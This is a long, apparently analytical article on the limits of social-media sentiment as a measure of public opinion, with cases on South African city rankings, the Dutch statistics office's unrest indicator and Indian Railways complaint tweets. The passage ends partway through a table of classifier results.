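The water figures are harder to explain away because people are reporting an event, not an opinion. Stats SA completed 20,095 face-to-face interviews at a random sample of homes across the country. If each "consumer" in its water table is a household, about 6% of households in Cape Town had a water cut of two days or more, compared with 26% in Tshwane, 35% in Johannesburg and 37% in eThekwini. But in DataEQ's figures, water makes up a similar share of service complaints in Cape Town (47%) and eThekwini (49%). Because these are shares of each city's complaints, they can be similar even when far more households lose water in one city than in the other.

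The two sources also differ on waste. DataEQ reports praise for the clean-up of Durban's beachfront, but households in eThekwini were more likely than those in the other three cities to report irregular waste removal. Officials can learn little about residential streets from praise for a popular beach. The sources agree more closely on Tshwane, where only 25.7% of households saw littering as a problem, the lowest share of the four.

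### Why Cape Town might look worse online

One reason may be that Cape Town's residents expected more of their municipality than those of any other metro, with an expectations score of 71.3 in Consulta's figures. People who expect a leak to be fixed within a day may post about one that people elsewhere have learned to put up with. Complaining may also seem more worthwhile in Cape Town, which scored 43.9 for handling complaints, compared with 28.6 for Johannesburg. The Citizen's *South Africans are truly fed up with country’s metros, survey reveals* gives almost the same complaint rate for Cape Town (47.9%) and Johannesburg (47.4%), although their satisfaction scores were nearly 15 points apart. The number of complaints therefore partly depends on whether people think it is worth complaining.

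Politicians also influence what people write about. DataEQ found that posts by Cape Town's mayor dealt with misinformation and political disputes, and drew more polarised reactions than the city's routine service updates. Tshwane's mayor, who was campaigning on clean-ups and law enforcement, had the highest score in DataEQ's *South African Mayors Sentiment Report* (2025), at +8%.

She was also popular offline. In the 2026 poll, 25.9% of Tshwane's voters named her as the ideal mayor, which eNCA pointed out was more than twice the share who planned to vote for her party. But when MarkData asked voters in the same poll whether the mayor and municipality had improved services, 67.2% chose the answer that they were "hopeless". Perhaps the online score reflected real approval of the mayor, and readers mistook it for approval of the city's services.

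### Where the 0.6% margin of error comes from

DataEQ's report gives its results a "95% confidence level and 0.6% margin of error". The figure follows from the standard formula for a random sample. If a share *p* of a large population holds some view, the margin of error for a sample of *n* is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The margin is widest when *p* is one half, which makes it 0.98/√n. With 23,319 mentions, that is 0.98/152.7, or 0.0064.

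This margin measures the chance error from labelling only 23,319 of the 296,497 mentions, provided that DataEQ chose them at random, which its method note does not specify. It applies to the collected mentions, not to the cities' residents. Labelling every mention would have reduced the margin to zero, but DataEQ would still have known nothing about people who wrote none. The margin also leaves out labelling mistakes.

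Even for the mentions, the 0.6% margin applies only to all four cities together. The cities' shares of the conversation ranged from 7% to 50%. If DataEQ split its labels in the same proportions, the smallest city had about 1,630 labels, which gives a margin of 2.4 percentage points for a simple share such as the percentage of negative mentions. The margin for a net score is usually wider, because each label can be −1, 0 or +1.

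Traditional pollsters make the same mistake. For *South African Voices* (Mfuto, Jowah and Cross, 2025), interviewers approached 3,156 people at places such as shopping centres and universities, with quotas for gender and area. The report claims a margin of error of ±5%, although people at a shopping centre are no more a random sample than people on X.

### How a small difference in who posts becomes a large error

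The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data*, worked out how far a sample that people select themselves into can be wrong. Suppose that a city has *N* adults. Let *G* be 1 for each adult who is dissatisfied with the city and 0 for everyone else. Let *R* be 1 for each of the *n* adults whose posts are in the sample and 0 for the rest. The share of dissatisfied people in the sample is the average of *R × G* divided by the average of *R*. Subtracting the true share gives the error:

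error = [average(R × G) − average(R) × average(G)] / average(R).

The top line is the covariance of *R* and *G*, which equals their correlation multiplied by their two standard deviations. Since *R* is 1 for *n* people out of *N*, its standard deviation divided by its average is √((N − n)/n). So

error = correlation between posting and opinion × √((N − n)/n) × standard deviation of opinion.

This is an identity, so it holds for any sample. Random selection keeps the correlation close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when people choose whether to post.

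Take a city of 4 million adults and suppose, generously, that each of the 23,319 labelled mentions came from a different one of them. Let half the adults be dissatisfied, which makes the standard deviation 0.5, and let the correlation be 0.005. Then

error = 0.005 × √(3,976,681/23,319) × 0.5 = 0.005 × 13.06 × 0.5 ≈ 0.033.

The sample's estimate would be off by about 3.3 percentage points, five times the stated margin. A random sample of only about 235 people, or (0.5/0.0327)², would have a typical error of that size.

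Even a correlation of 0.005 means here that 62 in every 10,000 dissatisfied adults are in the sample, compared with 54 of the others, so dissatisfied people are about 14% more likely to post. Meng estimated a correlation of about the same size, in the opposite direction, between supporting Donald Trump and saying so in surveys before the 2016 election. For complaints about a city, 14% may well be too low. If dissatisfied people were twice as likely to post, they would make up two thirds of the sample instead of half, an error of 16.7 percentage points. The 23,319 mentions would then be about as informative as a random sample of nine people.

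DataEQ could not reduce the error by labelling more mentions if dissatisfied people are 14% more likely to post, because they would be over-represented to the same degree in 296,497 posts as in 23,319. A larger *n* makes the square root in the formula smaller, but the correlation would rise from 0.005 to about 0.018, so the error would still be 3.3 points. Only the margin of error would shrink, making the wrong answer look more certain.

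### The Facebook vaccine survey

Such an error is easier to measure for vaccination than for public opinion, which can rarely be checked against a correct answer. In 2021 Facebook invited samples of its American users to take a daily survey run by the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University, and about 250,000 people responded each week. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared their answers with official records of how many adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

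In May 2021 the Facebook survey's estimate was 17 percentage points too high, and the estimate from a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks was 14 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos survey reached only about 1,000 people a week, but it recruited its panel more carefully and came close to the official figure. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey's 250,000 responses could be no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people. Under Meng's identity, a correlation of only about 0.011 is enough to produce a 17-point error in a population of some 255 million, the number of adults in the United States.

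Facebook at least chose whom to invite to its vaccine survey and asked everyone who took part the same question, while DataEQ did neither. DataEQ's error could still be smaller, because nobody has measured how strongly posting and dissatisfaction are related in South African cities. The vaccine survey proves that a huge sample can be badly wrong, but we can't use it to estimate how wrong DataEQ's sample is.

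If dissatisfied people were over-represented equally in all four cities, every score in DataEQ's ranking would be too low but the order would be right. Differences between the cities in expectations, in mayors' campaigns and in who is online make an equal bias unlikely. Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who worked on the Facebook survey, defended it against critics in a similar way. They said they had designed it mainly to follow changes over time and compare places, which it could do even if its overall level was off. But the survey's error grew during the spring of 2021, so it exaggerated the trend as well as the level.

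### Who posts, and how often

Simon Kemp's *Digital 2025* counted roughly 27 million social media accounts in South Africa in January 2025, equal to about two fifths of the population, but the share of people with an account is lower because some have several. X, the only social network that DataEQ names among its sources, had about 9 million South African users in 2020, and many users of any network read without posting. DataEQ's published summary does not give the number of people who wrote the mentions, or a breakdown of them by age, income or neighbourhood.

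That number could be much smaller than 23,319. The Pew Research Center's *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (Wojcik and Hughes, 2019) found that the most active 10% of adult American users wrote 80% of the tweets. South African users today may behave differently, but as an example, suppose that 5,000 people wrote the labelled mentions and that 500 of them wrote 80%. Those 500 would have written about 37 mentions each, and the other 4,500 about one each. If each person always posted in the same tone, the average would be as uncertain as one from about 776 people who had each posted once. The margin of error would be 3.5 points instead of 0.6, without accounting for selection bias.

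Counting each author once would solve this part of the problem, but it would do nothing about the people who never post.

### What reweighting can repair

Pollsters correct for an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to groups that it under-represents. Suppose that half of a city's adults are under 35, but 80% of its posters are. Among the posters, 30% of the younger people and 60% of the older ones are dissatisfied, which gives an unweighted figure of

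0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36%.

Weighting each younger poster by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each older one by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, gives the two age groups equal influence and changes the figure to 45%. That figure is right only if posters have the same opinions as other residents in their age group. If 50% of all younger residents and 70% of all older ones are dissatisfied, the true figure is 60%, and weighting has removed just 9 of the 24 points of error. Weighting also increases the chance error, because each older poster now counts as much as four younger ones. A sample of 1,000 weighted this way would be only as precise as an evenly balanced sample of 640.

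The Census Bureau's vaccine survey was a case of this. Its staff weighted the answers by age, sex, education, race and state, but the estimate was still 14 points too high. Professional pollsters also weight by politics, a practice Kennedy (2026) explains in the Pew Research Center's *Weighting Polls on Party Affiliation and Past Vote*. This can still leave a bias, because the weights can correct how many Trump voters a poll contains but not which kind. In *Polls may have too few Trump voters from red America*, the American pollster Morris (2026) found that even after weighting, one poll had twice as many Trump voters from the most Democratic zip codes as it should. Those voters were much more likely than other Trump voters to support Democrats for Congress.

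Social media posts are harder to weight than poll responses because pollsters can ask people their age, while a monitoring company has to guess it from names, photographs and writing style. Its mistakes carry over into the weights. Weighting also cannot correct for a missing group. If nobody in an informal settlement without internet access writes a post, the company has no posts from that group to weight.

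A city could find out how serious the problem is by adding a question to a random survey asking whether respondents have posted about their municipality in the last three months. If 100 out of 1,000 had, the city could compare their satisfaction with that of the other 900, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on the difference. That would be too imprecise to detect dissatisfied people posting 14% more often, but should usually be enough to detect them posting twice as often. Asking the question in all four cities would also help test whether the bias is similar enough to rank them meaningfully.

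## The Dutch statistics office's social unrest indicator

Statistics Netherlands (CBS) routinely runs the kind of random survey DataEQ would have needed to check its city scores, so it was much better placed to find out what a sentiment score measures. In 2017 it presented a chart of "social tension" based on public tweets, with peaks after terrorist attacks and after a missile brought down flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing nearly 200 Dutch people. According to Dutch News' *Tweets to measure signs of trouble* (2017), a spokesperson expected real-time analysis to let the office "foresee rising social tensions" and suggested that the police might be interested. The language technologist Florian Kunneman welcomed the project as a way to make the office less dependent on surveys, according to van Sandijk's *Using Twitter data to measure emotions*.

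Nearly six years later, a CBS team asked what the indicator measured. In *Validatie van de Sociale Spanningen Indicator* ("Validation of the Social Tensions Indicator"), Daas, Verweij and colleagues (2023) looked for errors in the data, traced peaks to events and compared the series with other statistics. They report many faults that no outsider could have found.

### From a list of words to a daily figure

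CBS started with in-depth interviews about feeling safe and unsafe, and noted the words people used. It kept the highest-ranked words, added synonyms, and narrowed the list to words common on social media. It combined this list with one from the WODC, the research centre of the justice ministry. The current list includes the Dutch words for violence, hate, abuse, fear, victim and revenge. Further search rules are meant to exclude posts about football or politics and posts from abroad.

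The posts come from Coosto, a Dutch company that collects public posts and news around the clock. It labels each one positive, negative or neutral by counting positive and negative words. For the second list, Daas and colleagues cite a ministry study by Bakker, Tops and colleagues, *Toepassing Social Media Data-Analytics voor het Ministerie van Veiligheid en Justitie*. A library catalogue lists Coosto as one of the institutions behind that study, so the company that supplied the posts and labels apparently also had a part in choosing the words.

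Every night CBS runs its search on Coosto's system and imports only the number of positive, negative and neutral posts and a cloud of frequent words. It stores no names or individual posts. This protects the people who write them, but it also prevents CBS from counting each person once or checking whether the people posting now are different from those posting five years ago.

Between September 2012 and August 2022, the search selected about 202 million posts, or 55,000 a day. Twitter supplied 57.2% of them, news 18.3%, forums 8.6%, Facebook 5.9% and blogs 5.2%. The share of news makes the posts a less direct measure of public feeling, because a newspaper report of a stabbing probably contains "violence" and "victim" and will count as negative even if nobody reads it.

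### Three ways to calculate unrest

CBS has calculated the indicator in at least three ways. CBS's *Methodology social tensions and emotions in society* says that the 2019 dashboard by default counted both positive and negative posts containing a listed word, as a share of all posts, because events that cause tension often increase both kinds. According to Daas and colleagues, the original 2018 indicator divided the number of negative selected posts by the number of all selected posts. They replaced this formula with the ratio of negative to positive selected posts.

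These formulas can give very different results. Suppose Dutch users write a million posts on an ordinary day, and 20,000 negative, 10,000 positive and 20,000 neutral posts contain a listed word. The next day a fierce public argument breaks out, the total rises to 1.1 million, and each of the three groups triples.

| Formula | Ordinary day | Day of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| (Negative + positive) / all Dutch posts | 3.0% | 8.2% |
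| Negative / all selected posts | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Negative / positive | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Only the first formula detects the argument. The new ratio does rise after an attack or a disaster, because people react with mostly negative posts. But it could miss a dispute in which one side posts more praise for a decision and the other posts more criticism.

Daas and colleagues changed the formula mainly because the number of neutral posts rose in early 2020 and distorted every version that included them. They considered two versions without neutral posts: negative posts as a share of all positive and negative posts, and the ratio of negative to positive posts. These had a correlation of 0.989, but they contain the same information. If the negative share is *p*, the ratio is *p*/(1 − *p*), so when the share rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 4. The team chose the ratio partly because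 its peaks are higher, but that is a result of the arithmetic and not evidence of more unrest. A better reason was that the ratio varied least when they ran the same search at different times.

The 2019 dashboard also had a rule for identifying unusual days. Prophet, a forecasting program developed at Facebook, estimated the general trend, and CBS drew a band of three standard deviations around it. Any day above the band counted as a day of increased tension. If ordinary variation followed a bell curve, chance alone would push the figure above the band about once every two years, so an alert would nearly always mean that something had happened. The event could be far away, though, and the 2017 version had a peak for the election of Donald Trump.

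### Errors that look like unrest

On 22 July 2016 the indicator had a peak that the team could not connect to any event, and the word cloud was full of advertising language. The peak was missing from an older copy of the Twitter data, which Daas and colleagues had obtained from Coosto in late 2018. Coosto's database had apparently later attached posts to the wrong day. The team found eight such false peaks since 2011.

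The team also introduced an error of their own when they revised the word list and included "hate*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. The number of selected posts rose sharply between 20 September and 15 December 2020 because the term also matched English posts. The team replaced it with "hatelijk*", the Dutch for "hateful", and excluded posts containing "the". They noticed the mistake because the series from the old list had no such jump. A term that added a small, steady number of irrelevant posts would have been much harder to spot.

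Coosto may also have changed how it labels posts. The series contains far more negative posts and far fewer neutral ones before 2015 than after, and the team suspects that the company used different classifiers in the two periods. If the later software labelled mild complaints as neutral instead of negative, the ratio would have fallen even if nobody's mood had improved. The indicator's trend has a hump between 2012 and 2015. Daas and colleagues suggest that it reflects the years when many young people used Twitter, but a change of classifier would explain it just as well.

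The revised word list selected about a third fewer posts than the old one. When the team calculated both series with the new formula, their correlation was only 0.379, so either series accounts for about 14% of the variation in the other. Daas and colleagues doubt that correlation suits series with so many spikes, but even the two trend lines, with the spikes removed, had a correlation of only 0.32. However, the team had examined 700 peaks using a previous version of the search and drawn much the same conclusions. Large events seem to stand out whichever words CBS uses, while the slow movement between them depends heavily on the list.

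### What it means to validate an indicator

Comparing a classifier's labels with those of human readers, as the South African and Hong Kong studies did, only shows whether the software labels posts as people do. Some earlier studies of social tension call this validation, but Daas and colleagues use the word for checking whether the finished series measures social unrest. They distinguish six kinds of validity.

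| Kind of validity | What it requires | What CBS did |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The measure looks relevant | No separate check |
| Content | It covers every aspect of the concept | Traced 430 peaks to events |
| Construct | It measures the intended concept and nothing else | Planned a check, but it duplicated the one for internal validity |
| Criterion | It agrees with another measure, either at the same time (concurrent) or later (predictive) | Compared it with economic, crime, trust and weather figures, but tested no forecasts |
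| Internal | The data and method support the conclusions | Studied the trend, the emotion series and the 100 highest peaks |
| External | The results hold for a wider group or in everyday life | Could not study who was posting |

The team also had to define social unrest. One definition they found describes social tension as a relationship between groups in which a small incident can cause an outburst. Another describes unrest as discontent that a group shares, with or without an opponent. Partly because of what they found in the peaks, they renamed the indicator from "tension" to the broader "unrest". The vocabulary has remained a problem for Dutch officials. Van Wonderen and Burggraaff (2024), in *Voorverkenning begrippenkader Maatschappelijke Onrust & -Stabiliteit*, examined whether the usual terms for unrest and stability are clear and measurable.

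### What the peaks respond to

One member of the team studied the word clouds of 430 days with a peak, including the 100 highest, and decided which event had caused each peak. Three others checked the results. The series has 1,815 peaks, on about half of all days. That is roughly what one would expect if every day above the trend counts as a peak, because the trend is a running median and half of all values lie above a median. A peak is therefore not necessarily a sign of unrest. The team often couldn't find a cause for the smaller peaks and suspected that some were due to chance.

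These are some of the 18 categories into which they sorted the events:

| Event | Peaks | Average height |
|---|---|---|
| War | 6 | 0.43 |
| Attacks | 40 | 0.40 |
| Disasters | 17 | 0.36 |
| Riots and demonstrations | 38 | 0.32 |
| COVID-19 | 26 | 0.31 |
| Politics | 81 | 0.23 |
| Other | 68 | 0.16 |
| Migrants | 22 | 0.13 |
| Economy | 7 | 0.12 |

Politics is the largest category, although the search rules should have kept it out. Sport caused 12 peaks and the weather six, because people complain about footballers and snow. The "other" category includes the Eurovision Song Contest and scandals at the tax office. Those scandals presumably include the childcare benefits affair, in which the tax office wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and which led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021. A government should want to learn of such a grievance years before it becomes a scandal,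 but a national ratio based on 55,000 posts a day is unlikely to change much when only the affected parents are writing about it.

The indicator mostly follows the news. Of the 100 highest peaks, 99 were reactions to an incident, a statement or a news item. The other came from schoolchildren tweeting about what they hated. After a major event, a few news reports appear, then people share and discuss them on Twitter over the next few hours. Most peaks are over within a day, but MH17 caused peaks for more than seven days in a row. Regional events that get little media attention often cause no peak. An official who reads a newspaper would already know about almost everything behind the highest peaks, and they don't support the hope in 2017 that CBS could foresee tension.

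Daas and colleagues judged that two groups opposed each other in 69 of the 100 cases, and that the topic might lead to incidents in 33. They reached these numbers by reasoning about the topics, assuming, for instance, that a riot in the Netherlands could lead to more unrest there but a riot abroad could not. They did not check how often incidents followed. They had asked the police for deployment figures, which would have allowed a real test, but the police had none available.

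The team also considered starting from known incidents and checking whether each had caused a peak. They decided against it because they already knew that major incidents, such as the 2019 tram shooting in Utrecht, showed up. They therefore examined the indicator's precision but not its recall. A list of all large protests and riots over ten years, including those that few newspapers covered, would have let them estimate how many the indicator missed.

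CBS also counts posts with words for fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and anger. Police representatives said these series help them interpret peaks in the main indicator. The busiest days for fear, sadness and disgust matched events that would cause those feelings. The anger series worked much less well. Many of its peaks had no clear cause, and others fell on days with snow or a match between the football clubs Ajax and Feyenoord. The highest peak came on 20 January 2022, when an online programme broadcast allegations of sexual abuse at the talent show The Voice of Holland. Many people were no doubt angry, but the programme is called *BOOS*, Dutch for "angry", and "boos" is one of the search terms, so posts that merely named the programme would also have counted as angry. Daas and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the anger series.

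### Consumer confidence but not unemployment

The team compared monthly averages of the indicator with other statistics from January 2012 to June 2022. The trust figures below are yearly, so each correlation between the indicator and trust has only ten data points.

| Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Consumer confidence | −0.77 |
| Yearly rise in consumer prices | +0.58 |
| Manufacturers' confidence | −0.21 |
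| Unemployment | −0.15 |
| Trust in parliament | −0.09 |
| Trust in civil servants | +0.01 |
| Trust in large companies | +0.69 |

CBS calculates consumer confidence from a monthly survey about the economy and people's own finances. When confidence fell, the social unrest indicator usually rose. Almost all of this relationship comes from the indicator's slow trend, which had a correlation of −0.78 with confidence, compared with −0.11 for the peaks. Daas and colleagues conclude that the trend is associated with something economic, such as prices and how much people feel they can afford. This is plausible, especially since the indicator also rose with inflation. But the indicator is built from words about violence and fear, and only seven of its 430 peaks were about the economy, so it is odd that its trend follows consumers' mood. If it measured economic hardship in general, it would probably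 also correlate with unemployment.

The figures on trust are more relevant to grievances against the government. Trust in parliament and civil servants had practically no relation to the indicator, nor did trust in the prime minister in a separate poll (−0.11). Trust in large companies had a strong correlation, but in the wrong direction, as people trusted companies more in years with more unrest. With ten data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. The team tested 11 kinds of trust, so even if none were related to unrest and all varied independently, there would be a 43% chance that at least one correlation exceeded that threshold.

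The indicator's correlation with the number of crime victims is 0.49 in the main text and −0.49 in the appendix, so the published comparison does not show whether unrest rose when crime rose or when it fell.

CBS could also have compared the trend with its own survey of how safe people feel, which is closest to the subject of its original word list. CBS's *Number of people who feel unsafe is rising* (2026) reports that feelings of insecurity have increased since 2021, after an earlier decline. The indicator's trend rose gradually from 2017 to 2022, so for part of that time posts became more negative while survey respondents said they felt safer. The survey runs only every two years, which leaves few points to compare, but it deserves more weight than consumer confidence in judging whether the indicator measures a sense of insecurity.

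The rise after 2017 came mainly from replies to posts and news stories, which had become more negative. The earlier version of the indicator excluded comments, so it would probably have shown a smaller rise. In early 2020, when the first coronavirus infections reached the Netherlands, the trend fell while the number of posts about fear rose sharply. Daas and colleagues cite this fall as one sign that the indicator changes when one would expect unrest. But an unrest indicator should rise at such times, and it can hardly fail a test that counts movement in either direction as a success.

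The team also could not study whether the people posting resemble the Dutch population, because Coosto's interface gave too little information about users. They argue that the indicator needs to measure only changes. This defence works only if the bias stays the same, as in the South African ranking. They also infer that changes in who posts can't fully explain the trend, because the trend agrees so well with consumer confidence. This reasoning is weak, since two series can drift in the same direction for unrelated reasons.

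### Whether such correlations last

CBS had found a similar correlation before. Patone and Zhang (2019), in *On two existing approaches to statistical analysis of social media data*, describe how Piet Daas and Marco Puts bought Dutch posts from Coosto for June 2010 to November 2013 and calculated a monthly net sentiment score, which had a correlation of 0.88 with consumer confidence. Daas and Puts chose to use all Facebook posts plus a filtered set of tweets because that combination had the highest correlation of those they tried. They had tested different platforms and filters, such as keeping only posts with personal pronouns or words about the economy.

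Choosing the best of many combinations makes a correlation look stronger than it is. If someone tried 20 selections of posts unrelated to consumer confidence or to each other, with ten independent data points for each, the best would typically have a correlation of about 0.6. The real selections overlapped, which reduces this effect, and 0.88 is well above 0.6. A fair test would still need to fix the selection first and then check it on later months.

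Three and a half years of monthly figures may seem to offer far more than ten independent points. But consumer confidence changes slowly, so each month largely repeats the one before. If *a* and *b* are the correlations of two series with their own values a month earlier, a rough formula for the effective number of months is

*n* × (1 − *ab*)/(1 + *ab*).

The comparison with the unrest indicator covers 126 months. If both series had a month-to-month correlation of 0.95, those months would carry only as much information as six or seven independent months (126 × 0.0975/1.9025). Two unrelated series would then reach a correlation of 0.77, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. A correlation of that size would therefore suggest a relationship, whereas with 126 independent months it would make one nearly certain.

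A stricter test for slow-moving series is whether they are cointegrated, meaning that some combination of them keeps returning to the same level, much as a dog on a lead stays near its walker however far they roam. Daas and colleagues found no cointegration between the unrest trend and consumer confidence. The two moved together for a decade, but the test gives no reason to expect that to continue.

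The best-known American correlation between tweets and survey results comes from *From Tweets to Polls*. O'Connor and colleagues (2010) compared the tone of tweets containing words such as "jobs" with surveys of consumer confidence in 2008 and 2009, and found correlations of up to about 0.8. Other researchers found a similar relationship through 2011, but it then disappeared. In *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*, Conrad and colleagues (2019) tried to recover it by separating tweets about employment from other tweets containing "jobs", using newer classifiers and calculating daily sentiment in several ways. None of this strengthened the relationship in either the old or the more recent tweets. Small choices, such as how many days to average over and how far to shift one series in time, could change the result substantially. They found no evidence that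 the original correlation had been more than chance.

Daas and colleagues cite stronger evidence for the Dutch case. A 2017 study by Jan van den Brakel and colleagues added social media sentiment to the model that CBS uses to estimate consumer confidence. The estimate became slightly more precise, so the posts contained some information that the model did not already have. CBS still needed the survey, both to produce the estimate and to check whether sentiment still tracked consumer confidence.

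Posts can also give an early indication of how people view a single policy. *Dutch General Public Reaction on Governmental COVID-19 Measures and Announcements* (2020) measured stance towards social distancing. Support on Twitter dropped below 50% in June 2020, in line with reports from the Dutch health institute RIVM, and then rose in June and July. RIVM's questionnaires confirmed the rise in September. Because fringe groups can amplify their views on Twitter, the researchers also checked Reddit and comments on the news site Nu.nl, and found a similar trend. A few months of agreement can't prove that the method will keep working, but the posts and questionnaires at least addressed the same question.

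### When a platform withdraws its data

Statistics Flanders, the statistics office of Belgium's Dutch-speaking region, designed a simpler measure. According to its *Flemish Twitter sentiment*, the office requested about 500 random Dutch-language tweets from Belgian accounts every hour, without using a word list to select them. It stored usernames to give every user equal influence, and promised to keep the tweets for at most 12 months after publishing the statistic.

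The office found that people often disagree about the sentiment of a tweet, a problem that more data would not solve. Reusens (2024), in *National Sentiment Statistics through Social Media*, reports that three people labelled 50,000 tweets to train the classifier. On tweets labelled by more than one of them, two people agreed only 66% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 51%. When shown the same tweet again, they repeated their own label 90% of the time. People of similar age, gender and location tended to label tweets more alike. The classifier agreed with the human labels 71.5% of the time, which made it about as good as another person. The remaining disagreement was largely about what counts as negative. A statistics office would have to decide whose reading of a tweet to treat as correct.

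In May 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company, Twitter suspended all its existing access packages for outside software. Reusens describes the free replacement as useless for this work and the paid ones as very expensive and likely to change. The office discontinued the statistic "for now" because it could no longer trust the data to be available and consistent. An official statistic needs to be comparable from year to year, and this one depended on data that a private company could withdraw.

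CBS gets its social media posts through a supplier, Coosto. Daas and colleagues think the advantages of this outweigh the drawbacks, since Coosto had the largest Dutch collection and adds new platforms as they become popular. But more than half of the selected posts came from Twitter, and a supplier can also lose access to a platform. If Coosto replaced tweets with posts from elsewhere, the series would continue but describe different people. Coosto keeps data for at most ten years, and for Facebook and Instagram only from January of the previous year, so CBS can never fully recalculate its series with a better word list.

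EU law now gives researchers a right to some of these data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to let qualifying researchers use publicly accessible data, in real time where technically possible. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply through national regulators for non-public data. Both routes cover only research into "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to public security or civic debate.

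A university project on how unrest spreads online would probably qualify. A statistics office that wants a permanent daily figure, and may share it with the police, fits the law less well, because the right is meant for research into particular risks, not for producing routine statistics. Enforcement has also been slow. The European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The free access that Flanders had relied on had ended two and a half years earlier.

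### What became of the indicator

Daas and colleagues conclude that the indicator measures several phenomena. They consider "social media unrest" the most important thing its peaks detect, and say some of it could lead to incidents offline. They planned to include questions about social media in a random survey in early 2023, and to ask respondents for their usernames and permission to analyse their posts. That survey would be a much better test than any of the correlations, because CBS could compare what people write online with what the same people tell an interviewer.

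CBS does not seem to have announced whether it still updates the indicator. Its *Research and innovation* page dates the project August 2024, but almost every project on the page has that date, including some that are years old. The indicator has not replaced surveys. Dutch News' *Trust in politics falling, more people joining protests* (2026) reports that, in CBS's yearly survey, trust in politics fell from 50.6% to 42.4% among people aged 25 to 35 but rose among those aged 18 to 25. An indicator that can't identify the age of people who post would have missed both changes. In a spring 2026 survey by HCSS (2026), a Dutch security think tank, the average mark people gave the country's social stability stayed at 6.1, but more people gave it a very low mark. A national ratio of negative to positive posts could not have separated that small, alienated group from everyone else.

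The Dutch police still work directly with posts. Müter's doctoral thesis, *Conceptualising Social Media for Proactive Intelligence Enhancement*, compares language models on hand-labelled tweets for the police team that monitors threats to public safety, including around large protests. The aim is to estimate early whether a protest might escalate, which is close to what CBS hoped for in 2017. The police need the posts themselves for this, whereas CBS imported only daily totals each night and so did not see individual writers.

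## Complaint posts to Indian Railways

Indian Railways needs individual posts because it wants to fix the problems they describe. When a passenger on a moving train writes to the ministry about a dry tap or a threatening stranger, staff try to send someone to the coach before the journey ends.

The ministry set up a department to handle complaint posts in July 2015, according to Firstpost. By 2017 it had about 150 staff across the railway's 68 divisions, and its Twitter account received around 6,500 mentions a day, of which about 3,000 were complaints. Staff verified the passenger and forwarded the message to the responsible division. In the original design, according to Elets eGov, headquarters would pick out the "actionable" tweets and forward them through the divisions' own Twitter accounts, so anyone could see officials pass a complaint to one another.

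### From a tweet to a complaint number

The Railway Board, which runs the network, ended this practice in October 2019 by feeding posts into RailMadad, the system that already handled complaints by phone, text message and web form. Railway Board's *RailMadad* (2019), a letter to all general managers, describes the process. Language software processes the posts, which an agent then sees on a dashboard. The agent asks the passenger for a mobile number by direct message and lodges the complaint. RailMadad then sends the passenger a reference number, and later the division's answer.

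Between 10 and 23 October, RailMadad registered 6,659 complaints from social media, or about 476 a day. That is about 16% of the 3,000 a day that staff counted in 2017. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a complaint, but some of the gap probably comes from repeated posts and from passengers who never sent a number.

Social media supplied 20.2% of all complaints from 1 to 23 October, even though RailMadad included posts on only 14 of those days. Its share has since fallen. NDTV's *Railways Flooded With Over 61 Lakh Passenger Complaints In 2 Years* reports about 3.2 million complaints in the financial year 2024–25, of which 212,000 came through social media and more than 2 million through the telephone helpline. Software that analyses posts could therefore identify fewer than 7% of passengers' complaints, even if it worked perfectly.

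### Complaint, suggestion or thanks

Rawat and Kaushik (2021), two computer scientists, proposed software to reduce the work of the railway's Twitter staff, who they said were still analysing tweets by hand. The software would classify each tweet as a complaint, a suggestion or an appreciation. It would also check whether a complaint contained enough information, assign it to a category such as bedding or catering, and send it to a division.

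The proposed method would classify tweets by labelling every word positive, negative or neutral. A tweet made up mostly of negative and neutral words counts as a complaint, one with mostly positive and neutral words as an appreciation, and one with mostly neutral words as a suggestion. Negative words are those that indicate some kind of malfunction. The rule works for the paper's example of a water leak at Bhandup station, because "leakage" is such a word. But it would class an invented tweet, "No water in coach S4 since Nagpur", as a suggestion, because none of the words is negative on its own, unless somebody had added the phrase "no water" to the list.

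Their check for missing information is more promising. A complaint about a running train needs a PNR, the booking number staff use to look up the passenger's other details, and one about a failed payment needs a user ID, mobile number and transaction number. Software can search a complaint for these without judging its tone, and ask the passenger for any that are missing. Rawat and Kaushik did not test any of these steps.

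A year earlier, Anand, Gautam and colleagues tested a way to build the word list from the posts themselves (*An Iterative Approach for Identifying Complaint Based Tweets in Social Media Platforms*, 2020). Their data covered transport in general, not Indian Railways. They took 500 posts from a transport forum and extracted 50 words and two-word phrases that were frequent in particular posts but rare across the collection. They then searched Twitter for these terms, which returned 19,300 tweets, and added 2,500 random tweets for variety.

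Two people then read 1,500 of the tweets and marked 326 as raising a grievance about transport. The researchers took the most distinctive terms from those 326 and searched the whole collection for them. They compared the terms in the tweets they found with those in 5,000 random tweets, discarded the terms common in both, and used the rest for the next search. After four rounds no new terms appeared, and they had 7,200 tweets relevant to transport. Unlike a fixed list, this method can pick up words that nobody thought of at the start, but it can still miss complaints that share no words with those already found.

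Finally, they labelled 2,000 of the relevant tweets by hand and found 702 complaints. They then trained simple classifiers on different features of the text.

| Features | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Which words occur | 75.3% | 0.71 |
| Capital letters and repeated punctuation | 72.5% | 0.67 |
| Whether the tweet makes a request | 70.1% | 0.66 |
| Sentiment, best of four word lists | 68.7% | 0.63 |
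| Sentiment, worst of four word lists | 67.9% | 0.59 |

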